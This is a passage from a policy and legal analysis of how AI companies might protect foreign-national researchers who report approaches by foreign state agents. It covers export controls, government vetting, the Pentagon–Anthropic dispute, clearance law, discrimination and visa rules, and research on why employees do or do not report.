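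But the order's published terms did not stop Anthropic from paying its staff. At the pay in the earlier example, 18 days of salary and vesting would have cost $75,000.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Lutnick's order was unusual, but the rule behind its effect on staff is decades old. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Showing it to the researcher in San Francisco could therefore count as an export to her home country. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees or people with asylum, wherever they were born.

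AI companies face a particular difficulty because a model can produce controlled information on request. Just Security gives the example of a pre-release test of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. The model's answers could be controlled even if the model is not, so the researcher might need a licence for some of her work even without a new order.

Companies in other industries manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may use which controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department expects the plan to cover management's commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. If an employee needs a licence, the company applies for that person individually and submits a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will go elsewhere. The company must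 keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decide. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals, and under the separate rules for military technology the government's policy is to refuse them licences.

A plan can help the researcher because the company writes it before she reports anything. If the plan lets people in her position query unreleased models, and the company lowers her access a week after her report, the company has to explain what changed. Without a plan, it could say that it had always meant to restrict people like her.

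The researcher's report can also count against her in security screening. Just Security recommends a closer review of anyone who queries unreleased models, looking for signs such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing contact with those countries' agents. She would have volunteered some of this information in her report, so the company could say it lowered her access because of the screening result and not the report.

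The government's guidelines for security clearances suggest a way to limit this. They treat close relatives abroad as a possible concern, but count it in a person's favour if she promptly reported contacts, requests or threats from abroad as the rules required. Just Security suggests companies adapt these guidelines for their most sensitive jobs. A company that did so should keep this provision and extend it to everyone it screens. The visit would still count as a risk, but the researcher would be better off than a colleague who had hidden one.

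### What the White House memorandum says about vetting

About a week before the export directive, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on the use of AI in national security. It gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

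This wording does not require any company to vet its staff or to remove anyone who fails. It also gives the researcher no way to challenge a vetting result, because the memorandum expressly creates no enforceable rights.

A company with government contracts may feel less free to refuse than the word "willing" suggests. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though an agency may grant an exception for up to a year. Those policies include ensuring that no supplier can disable or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. They do not mention vetting a supplier's employees, so refusing help with it would not obviously be a ground for ending a contract, but a company that wants to keep the customer still has a reason to accept.

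Just Security proposes that the government keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect intelligence sources and avoid some state disclosure rules, but the researcher would face a restriction that nobody at the company could explain to her and no outside reviewer could test. If companies adopt this arrangement, they should at least confine each recommendation to access, such as whether she should handle model weights, and exclude employment matters such as her salary.

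### How much pressure a customer can apply

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over terms of use, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

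A senior Pentagon official said the department would make Anthropic "pay a price" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply its models without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. By 3 March President Trump and Hegseth had made the designation, told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

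Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August Lin struck down one designation and the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused the two uses, and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

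The government brought up the company's foreign staff only after it had made the designation. Axios reported on 19 March that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, had told a court that Anthropic's employment of many foreign nationals, including people from China, increased the security risk. Lin wrote that by August the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government still relied on was "trust". The dispute therefore started over something else, and the government used the foreign workforce as a convenient argument once it was already in conflict with the company.

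The researcher could take some comfort from this history, because Anthropic kept its position even though it lost a great deal by doing so. But Anthropic had taken that position publicly and considered it central to its purpose. A request to move one employee off a project would be private, and the company would lose almost nothing by agreeing. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. The model clause's $2.7 million is less than 1.4 percent of that, so it would not deter a company that expected to lose such a contract by keeping her.

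Going to court would not reliably protect her job either. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because it saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk reported. A court would give one researcher's lost income even less weight against a military need.

A company also cannot assume that satisfying one department will satisfy another. In September Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and that he trusted it. The next day Michael announced that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). If a promise lapses whenever "the government" objects, one official's objection could therefore make it lapse even when another official disagrees.

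### What a cleared contractor has to report

To do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance, which the government grants to the company as a whole. Anthropic received one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting, according to Lin. Companies with this clearance must follow a federal regulation, 32 CFR 117.8, which sets out what they have to report:

- The company must promptly send the FBI a written report of any actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations.
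- It must tell the agency that oversees its clearance about suspicious contacts with cleared employees. These include attempts to get classified information from them and signs that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them.
- It must report adverse information about a cleared employee, meaning information that reflects badly on the person's integrity or suggests that they may not be able to protect classified information.

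The second and third duties probably do not cover the researcher, because only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. The first could cover her if the company thought the officials' visit was part of an attempt to steal its technology. But if officials visited the parents of a naturalised colleague with a clearance and asked about his work, the company would probably have to report it, and he would have to report it himself.

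The company therefore cannot promise a cleared employee that his report will stay within the company. It could promise to tell only those the law requires it to tell, to warn him first unless officials forbid it, and to pay for a lawyer to accompany him to any interview.

The earlier plan, in which a lawyer first describes the case without naming the employee, does not suit cleared staff because the company officer who hears it may have to report the visit at once. A cleared employee should consult the lawyer and then immediately report under their own name.

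Small mistakes are a harder case. If an employee admits that he answered a stranger's questions, the company could keep its promise not to punish him and still have to report the mistake as adverse information. The government might then withdraw his clearance. The company should say this plainly in the agreement, because an employee who learned about it only after coming forward would reasonably feel that he had walked into a trap.

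Congress may extend these duties. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report who has access to their model weights. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours. If the bill passed, the company might have to give the Pentagon details of the researcher's access even if she had never reported anything.

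### Clearance decisions and the courts

If the government withdraws the naturalised colleague's clearance, he will find it very hard to get a court to review the decision. The leading case concerns Thomas Egan, who worked at a naval base in Washington State that maintained Trident submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of past convictions, his failure to disclose some of them, and an earlier drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance.

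In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing Egan a security clearance. The board could check only whether the Navy had refused the clearance and whether it could feasibly have moved him to a job that did not require one. The court wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", and that judges are traditionally reluctant to interfere in national security unless Congress has told them to.

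An employer cannot use this rule to shield its own decisions from review. Raytheon, a defence contractor, fired Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, after the government refused him a clearance. He sued for discrimination, alleging that Raytheon had kept non-Iranian engineers who had lost their clearances. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a court could hear his claim because it could decide, without judging the government's decision, whether the job really required a clearance and whether Raytheon had treated similar employees alike. Zeinali still lost because he had too little evidence that Raytheon's explanation was a pretext.

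The company cannot give the colleague his clearance back, but it can promise to move him to unclassified work at the same pay. A traditional defence contractor may have little unclassified work to offer, but an AI company that sells mostly to the public has plenty, so it would struggle to argue that it had no use for someone without a clearance.

### What discrimination law still forbids

A company under pressure might want to restrict everyone from one country. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by national origin in hiring, dismissal, pay and conditions. The company could not lawfully dismiss the researcher for being born in a country it distrusts. It would argue that it had acted because of the visit, and a court would then ask whether it had treated an American-born colleague with in-laws in the same city similarly.

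Under Title VII's national security exception, an employer may reject an applicant or dismiss an employee who does not meet a security requirement that the government has imposed on the job under a statute or executive order. A clearance requirement is the usual example. A security rule made by the company itself would not qualify, nor would an official's informal remark that he would prefer certain people to leave.

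The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that Title VII's ban on national-origin discrimination does not cover discrimination by citizenship. A company that restricted all non-citizens might therefore comply with Title VII, unless it used citizenship as a cover for excluding people of a particular origin.

Congress partly filled this gap with section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, which forbids employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring or dismissal. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not permanent residents who fail to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. It does not protect anyone on a temporary work visa, including the researcher. Even for the people it protects, it allows distinctions that a law, regulation, executive order or government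 contract requires, and it does not cover a loss of access or pay.

Section 1324b protects largely the same people who can receive the company's controlled technology without a deemed-export licence. The researcher is in neither group, so the company has a reason to restrict her access, and she can't rely on section 1324b if it goes further and dismisses her. She may have another claim under section 1981 of title 42, an 1866 civil-rights law that the Ninth Circuit has read as protecting non-citizens from discrimination in making contracts. But the company would have a strong defence for any restriction that the export rules actually required.

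### Access and livelihood

The company should therefore make the employee two separate promises. The first is to restore her access when the law allows and the security risk has passed, though the company cannot guarantee that this will happen. The second is to maintain her pay and grade, let her shares continue to vest, fund her lawyer and keep sponsoring her visa. The company can make this promise in much firmer terms because it controls these decisions.

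The model clause needs an addition to keep the two apart:

*If a statute, licence condition or written government order forbids the Company to give you access, the Company may withdraw that access and nothing else. It will show the order to the outside reviewer, and to you if the law allows. A request that the Company could lawfully refuse is not an order.*

The last sentence stops the company from using every official's phone call as an excuse. The company may still give in to a customer's request, but it must then treat the result as its own decision and pay whatever the agreement requires.

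The table shows how the promises would fare under each kind of pressure. The last row is about the naturalised colleague because the researcher has no clearance to lose.

| Pressure | Access | Pay, grade and equity | Legal help | Visa sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order | Lost at once | Hold | Holds | Company can continue it |
| Vetting recommendation | Probably lost | Hold | Holds | Company can continue it |
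| Customer's threat | Company may give way | Hold, unless the customer wants her gone altogether | Holds | Ends if she is dismissed |
| Duty to report to officials | Depends on what they do next | Hold | Holds, and is most useful here | Company can continue it |
| Loss of clearance | Classified work lost | Hold if the company has other work | Holds | Not needed |

The promise is weakest when a customer wants the researcher fired. The Pentagon's ban on contractors doing even unrelated business with Anthropic shows that a customer may demand far more than its own security requires. If the company complied, the researcher would have her $2.7 million but no job or sponsorship. Her shares could also be worth less by then, since a public fight with the government may make the company less attractive to investors.

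The visa rules make it easier to keep paying her without giving her access. When a company petitions for an H-1B visa, the most common visa for skilled workers, it must state whether it needs an export licence to share its technology with the employee. If it does, it promises to withhold the technology from her until it has the licence. The government therefore already lets a company sponsor someone before it can show her all its technology. Labor Department rules also generally require the employer to keep paying an H-1B worker's salary when it has no work for her, though they do not protect her shares.

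The company should explain to her the limits of its sponsorship. It can file petitions on time and pay the fees, but officials decide whether to approve the petitions. If the company moves her to a substantially different job while her access is restricted, it may have to file an amended petition. Her temporary work, such as research on models that are already public, should therefore stay close to the job described in her existing petition.

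A year away from the newest models could harm her career even on full pay, because her knowledge will be out of date and other employers may wonder what she has been doing. The agreement could let her leave after 12 months without access and collect the same payment as if the company had dismissed her. On the earlier figures, the company would have spent $1.5 million on her pay and shares during that year and would then owe her another $2.7 million. If a licence could restore her access, these costs would give the company good reason to apply for one in the first week.

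## Would a foreign-national employee believe the promise?

A company could sign such an agreement, mean every word of it and still hear nothing, because the researcher has to decide before she has seen the company keep its word. Her choice comes down to an inequality. She reports if

p × L < B

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the company will punish her, L is what she would lose if it did, and B is what she gains by reporting, such as help for her parents and no longer having to keep the secret alone. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so the units are arbitrary.

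Suppose B is 15 for both the researcher and an American colleague. The colleague would lose 40 if the company punished him, so he reports only if he thinks the chance of punishment is below 37.5 percent. The researcher would lose 100, so she reports only if she thinks it is below 15 percent. If both put the chance at 25 percent, he reports and she stays silent, although they trust the company equally. A company that hears less from its foreign staff should therefore not assume that they are less loyal or trust it less.

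The company could try to raise B by threatening to punish anyone who hides an approach. The threat might get an employee to report on the day she is approached, but if she hesitated for a month, it would discourage her from reporting because she would also have to confess to the delay. Offering her useful help is a safer way to raise B.

### What a work visa adds to the loss

A foreign researcher who loses his job may have to leave the country before he finds another, whereas an American engineer can take a few months to look. According to guidance reproduced by Temple University, workers in several visa classes, including the H-1B, can have a grace period of up to 60 days after their employment ends, or until their authorised stay runs out if that is sooner. Officials have discretion to allow less.

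*Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025), guidance from the federal immigration agency USCIS, listed some ways to stay longer, such as having a new employer file a petition or applying for a work permit on the ground of "compelling circumstances". If the worker did nothing in time, she and any dependants might have to leave. Sixty days is not long to find a specialised research job and have the new employer's lawyers prepare a petition, especially if her old manager is hinting at a security problem.

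Her position weakened in 2026. Some workers used to gain time to look for a job by switching to visitor status, which USCIS guidance allowed. Mondaq's *H-1B to B-1/B-2 Change of Status After Termination* reports that USCIS had archived the guidance as of 31 March, and that officials have since, in some cases, treated job-hunting as an improper main purpose for a visitor's stay.

The government also wants to abolish the grace period. Maurer (2026) reported in *Proposed End to 60-Day H-1B Visa Grace Period Raises Concerns* on 11 August that the White House budget office was reviewing a proposal to do so. *DHS Moves Closer to Eliminating the 60-Day Grace Period for H-1B Workers*, from Barnes & Thornburg, says the review ended on 27 August, which left the Department of Homeland Security free to publish the proposal. Publication alone would not change the rule, since an agency normally has to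 consider public comments before issuing a final version. But an employee deciding whether to report now has to consider that the 60 days may be gone if the company later fires her. If that raised her L from 100 to 150, she would report only if she put the chance of punishment below 10 percent, even though her employer had done nothing to worry her.

She may also be waiting for a green card. In the early stages the application usually depends on her employer, so if she lost her job she might have to start again with a new sponsor. Later, she can often keep her place in the queue or transfer the application to a similar job. If she is three months from a safer stage, she has a good reason to wait until then to report, though the company would much rather hear from her now.

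If she loses her visa, she may have to return to the country whose officials she reported, which adds to her loss. The state might also find out about her report while she still has her job, and punish her parents. No employer can promise that this will not happen. Suppose she puts the chance of this at 2 percent and the loss at 300. That takes 6 from her B of 15, so she now reports only if the chance of punishment by the company is below 9 percent. The company can reduce the risk to her parents by telling very few people about her report.

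It can also reduce L directly. Severance pay helps with her rent but does not extend her stay, because she normally receives it after her job ends. Six months' paid notice could be worth much more to her than the same sum in severance, if immigration officials accept that she remains employed during the notice period. Her lawyer should check this, particularly if the company does not want her to work during those months.

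### What workers believe about the law

Much less is known about p. The best evidence on what American workers believe suggests that many trust the law too much. Kim (1997), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, approached 398 people who were claiming unemployment benefits in the St. Louis area of Missouri, and 337 took part in her survey. The questionnaire described several dismissals and asked whether a court would find each one lawful.

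In one case, an employer dismissed someone for telling a supervisor that a colleague was stealing. This was lawful in Missouri, but 79 percent of respondents said it was not. Even more, 89 percent, thought an employer could not lawfully dismiss someone out of personal dislike. Only about one in ten got it wrong when a dismissal was unlawful, so respondents were not simply guessing. Most seem to have assumed that an employer needs a good reason to dismiss someone.

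Disclaimers did little to correct workers who misunderstood the law. In Kim's study, 277 respondents did not know that an employer could lawfully replace a worker with someone cheaper. Kim showed them a personnel manual that reserved the right to dismiss anyone "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause", and 74 percent still thought the dismissal was unlawful.

Kim (1999), in *Norms, learning, and law*, found very similar answers in New York and California, although the three states' laws differ considerably. People who had been fired, or had been responsible for firing others, were not significantly more accurate. Estlund, a law professor, pointed out that employers benefit from the mistake because staff feel secure while employers can still dismiss anyone at will.

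If the researcher shares this belief, she will report too readily. She may assume that the law protects her, ignore the disclaimer in her offer letter and find out only after her dismissal that she has no claim. The company would get its report only because she had misunderstood her position. A company that wants her to trust it for good reasons should tell her what the law does not cover, even if this makes some staff more cautious.

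There are several reasons to doubt that a foreign-national employee shares this belief. Most of Kim's first respondents had lost their jobs, and only about 5 percent had earned $50,000 or more a year in their last one. Kim did not report their citizenship. More educated respondents did slightly better, but the 18 with some graduate study on average answered only half of the six questions that best tested the at-will rule correctly.

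Kim also asked what a court would decide, not what an employer would do. The researcher could be certain that a dismissal was illegal and still expect it, because she would probably have left the country before a court heard her case. Kim's explanation is that workers confuse the law with their sense of fairness. Dismissing someone who caught a thief seems plainly unfair. If a foreign state can threaten a researcher's parents, moving her may seem harsh but reasonable, perhaps even to her, so she might not expect the law to forbid it.

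### Assurances that frighten people

Accounting researchers James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault found that describing protections against retaliation in detail can raise p, even when a company does so to lower it. They tested 68 graduate auditing students, who had worked as auditors for about a year on average. The American Accounting Association's 2016 press release, *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests*, describes the experiment.

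The students read about an accountant who discovers that the partner in charge of an audit has clearly broken the profession's independence rules. Half read a short description of the firm's anonymous hotline. The others read the same description followed by a promise that nobody who reported would suffer retaliation, including "threatening behavior, harassment, loss of job or promotion". The students then rated how likely the accountant was to use the hotline, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 5.97 with the short description and 5.09 with the added promise.

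Wainberg and Perreault concluded that the list had made retaliation easier to imagine. According to the press release, the list raised the perceived risk to the accountant's career by about 25 percent. The release must have swapped the two groups' averages, 4.97 and 6.18, because as printed they show the opposite. *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear* (Hellegaard, 2016), a report from Wainberg's university, also says that such language evokes fear.

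This is one small experiment, and there appears to be no direct replication. The students predicted what somebody else would do and had nothing to lose. The promise was also weak. It offered no compensation and told anyone who suffered retaliation to complain to their direct supervisor or human resources, which is little reassurance if the culprit runs the audit. The students may have reacted to that advice as much as to the list. The experiment also did not test how people would respond to the same list in a signed contract that pays them if the company breaks it.

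The result is still a reason to be careful with the model clause's list of forbidden penalties. A lawyer needs that list, because a vague promise is hard to enforce, but the company could keep it in the agreement. Its everyday messages could say that it wants to hear about foreign approaches and will help anyone who reports one. Wainberg and Perreault advised companies to avoid vivid lists and to publicise cases that had gone well, but they did not suggest dropping the ban on retaliation.

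### What has led people to report more

Studies of real complaints avoid asking people to imagine what they would do. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. The rise in complaints was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

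Higher benefits reduced L in the inequality, and people reported more even though their employers had promised nothing new. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were well founded. This should reassure a company that worries that offering compensation would attract false reports.

The researcher differs from these workers because unemployment benefits would replace very little of her pay and would be of little use if she had to leave the country. Comparable protection would have to give her time to stay in the country as well as money. The workers were also complaining to a regulator about their employer, whereas she would be telling her employer about someone else.

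Publicity can help too. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a cutoff to decide which violators to name in press releases. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses that cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from other differences between workplaces. After a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15 percent at nearby facilities in the same industry. The effect was stronger when the release featured misconduct that whistleblowers had reported, and in counties where employees had better protection.

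An AI company cannot announce that a named researcher reported visits to her parents. With an employee's permission, it could describe a case from several years ago, with the details changed, and say what it did to help. The stronger effect in counties with better protection suggests that such stories work best when staff also have firmer protection.

Laws can change behaviour even if employees misunderstand them. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studied states that barred employers from dismissing workers for whistleblowing or claiming injury compensation. Injuries fell substantially, and the spread of these rules explains 14 percent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Since Kim found that workers' beliefs barely followed differences in state law, the rules may have worked mainly by making employers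 more careful. A statute could also protect the researcher by making company lawyers more careful, but it would not necessarily persuade her to report.

The closest evidence on immigrants is *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, which links immigration enforcement to fewer worker complaints and less safe workplaces. It covers safety complaints rather than reports of foreign pressure, and a researcher with a visa and a lawyer is much better protected than many of the people who fear immigration enforcement. Still, it suggests that fear of losing the right to stay can stop people from reporting things they otherwise would.

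### Counting approaches without identifying anyone

A company that receives six reports in a year cannot tell whether foreign states approached six employees or sixty. It could survey everyone, but those who had kept quiet would probably keep quiet again. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a way round this problem while trying to find out how many of 2,245 workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh had been harassed by their supervisors.

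Their method, which they call hard garbling, automatically records some "no" answers as "yes". An AI company with 2,000 employees could use it as follows:

1. Before the survey starts, software randomly selects 400 of the 2,000 employees. Nobody learns who they are.
2. The survey explains the procedure to everyone, then asks whether anyone who may have been acting for a foreign state has approached them or their family in the past year.
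3. The software records every "yes" as "yes". It also records "yes" for the 400 selected employees, whatever they answer. Everyone else's "no" stays "no".
4. The software deletes the list of selected employees and the original answers. If it kept the list, anyone could see that a "yes" from an employee who was not on it must be genuine.
5. An analyst works out how many employees really answered "yes".

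For the last step, let π be the share of employees whom the software selects, here 0.2. The estimate is

true share = (recorded share − π) / (1 − π)

Suppose 40 employees answer "yes". On average, eight of them will be among the 400 selected, so the software changes the other 392 selected answers from "no" to "yes". The company sees 432 "yes" answers, or 21.6 percent. The formula gives (0.216 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.02, or 40 of the 2,000 employees. An employee whose recorded answer is "yes" can truthfully say that more than nine in ten such answers are automatic.

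Boudreau and colleagues also show why the software should select a fixed number of people. In this example, the estimate of 40 would then typically be off by about three. If the software instead gave each employee a separate one-in-five chance of selection, the estimate would typically be off by about 22, which would make it nearly useless.

An older method asks people to roll a die in private and answer "yes" if it lands on certain numbers, whatever the truth is. Many say "no" anyway because they do not want even a false "yes" on their record. Once enough people do this, a "yes" again suggests that the person really has something to report. Hard garbling avoids this problem because the software changes some "no" answers to "yes" itself.

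The effect in Bangladesh was large. When interviewers asked directly, 1.5 percent of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8 percent sexual harassment, according to VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers. With hard garbling, the estimates were 5.7 and 7.7 percent. The researchers also had some interviewers build trust by chatting with workers about family and hobbies, which had no clear effect on its own. Workers seem to have responded more to a procedure that protected them than to a friendly interviewer, which is a caution for a company that relies on a sympathetic head of security.

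Like an anonymous hotline report, the survey cannot help or protect the researcher herself. If she answers "yes", the company sees 432 such records and cannot tell that hers is genuine. Her answer would not count as a report under the model clause either, because the company could truthfully say it never knew. The company also could not fairly restrict the access of all 432 people. It could offer every employee a free consultation with an outside lawyer, which would reach the 40 without identifying them.

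The survey can show the company how much its staff trust it. If the survey estimates that 40 employees have been approached and the security team has received six reports, about 34 people have not reported an approach. A test call to the company's hotline would show only whether reports get through, not how many employees dare to make them. The company could repeat the survey after introducing a signed agreement to see whether the gap has narrowed.

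Employees still have to believe that the software does what the survey says, so an outside university should run the survey and the company should never receive individual records. Some foreign staff will still falsely answer "no", so the company should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### What AI staff and famous whistleblowers suggest

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. It says its research suggests that staff suspect a report would achieve nothing or might even be a trap. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. If so, an employee could reveal that she had something to report just by trying to find out how. A company can easily fix this by requiring everyone to take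 the training and not recording who opens the policy.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or how it chose them. People who answer a whistleblowing organisation's questions are probably more worried than their colleagues. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) also cites anonymous surveys in which AI employees said they feared retaliation. But AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote it, so those surveys may overlap with AIWI's.

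The fear of "subtle, indirect consequences" that one of AIWI's respondents described could be enough to keep the researcher quiet. Suppose she sees a 50 percent chance that her manager will sideline her, which she counts as a loss of 20. Subtracting that expected loss of 10 from her B of 15 leaves 5, so she now reports only if she thinks the chance of the worst outcome, a loss of 100, is below 5 percent.

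She may also judge the risk from well-known cases. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers whose cases date from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and between 20 and 30 percent unjustly lost their jobs. These are ranges because the public record was sometimes unclear. In at least 43 percent of cases, fear of retaliation had weighed against speaking up.

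The researcher should not take 60 percent as her p and conclude that she should report only if she has less than 25 to lose. Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Such lists leave out reports that ended quietly. Unlike the researcher, almost all the people in the sample had exposed wrongdoing by their own organisation, which then had a motive to silence them.

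The study is more useful for showing what people do when they lose faith in their employer. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83 percent had gone outside. If a company handles the first few reports of foreign approaches badly, employees may take later ones straight to the FBI or not report them at all.

Beri and Baker also suggest giving international whistleblowers S visas, which the US government reserves for people who help it with criminal or terrorism cases. This would greatly reduce the researcher's L, because she could stay in the country even if she lost her job. But her employer cannot promise her an S visa, because a law enforcement agency has to request it and Congress allows only a few hundred a year.

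### The study that is missing

None of these studies tested whether foreign-national staff at AI companies would report a foreign approach, or which promise would persuade them to. A university could find out at modest cost. It could recruit 680 employees on work visas from several AI companies, along with a comparison group of US citizens, and have them all read about two officials who visit an employee's parents. Each participant would also read one of four promises, chosen at random:

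- a single sentence saying that nobody will suffer for reporting;
- the same sentence with a list of forbidden penalties;
- the signed model clause, with its payment and retired judge;
- the model clause with six months' paid notice added.

Participants would then say whether they would report the visit that week, how likely they thought punishment was, and how bad punishment would be compared with keeping the secret. With 170 visa holders reading each promise, the study would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 40 to 55 percent.

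The answers would also show why a promise worked. If the model clause made punishment seem less likely, employees believed the company would keep its word. If they thought punishment was just as likely but less damaging, they still distrusted the company and were relying on the payment. The company could then get more reports by raising the payment, but no one would believe its promise until several employees had reported pressure and been treated well.

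People do not always do what they say they would, so a second stage should measure real reports. Ten companies could adopt the agreement in random order over two years, with an outside body running the garbled survey at each every six months. If named reports rose from six to 16 for every 40 estimated approaches, and rose soonest at the companies that adopted the agreement first, that would be much better evidence than any answer about an imaginary visit.

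The researchers should ask whether participants are on a work visa but not where they come from, because a file showing how employees from a particular country respond to pressure would be very useful to that country's intelligence service. Without knowing participants' countries, however, the researchers could not tell whether the promise fails with employees from the countries that apply the most pressure.
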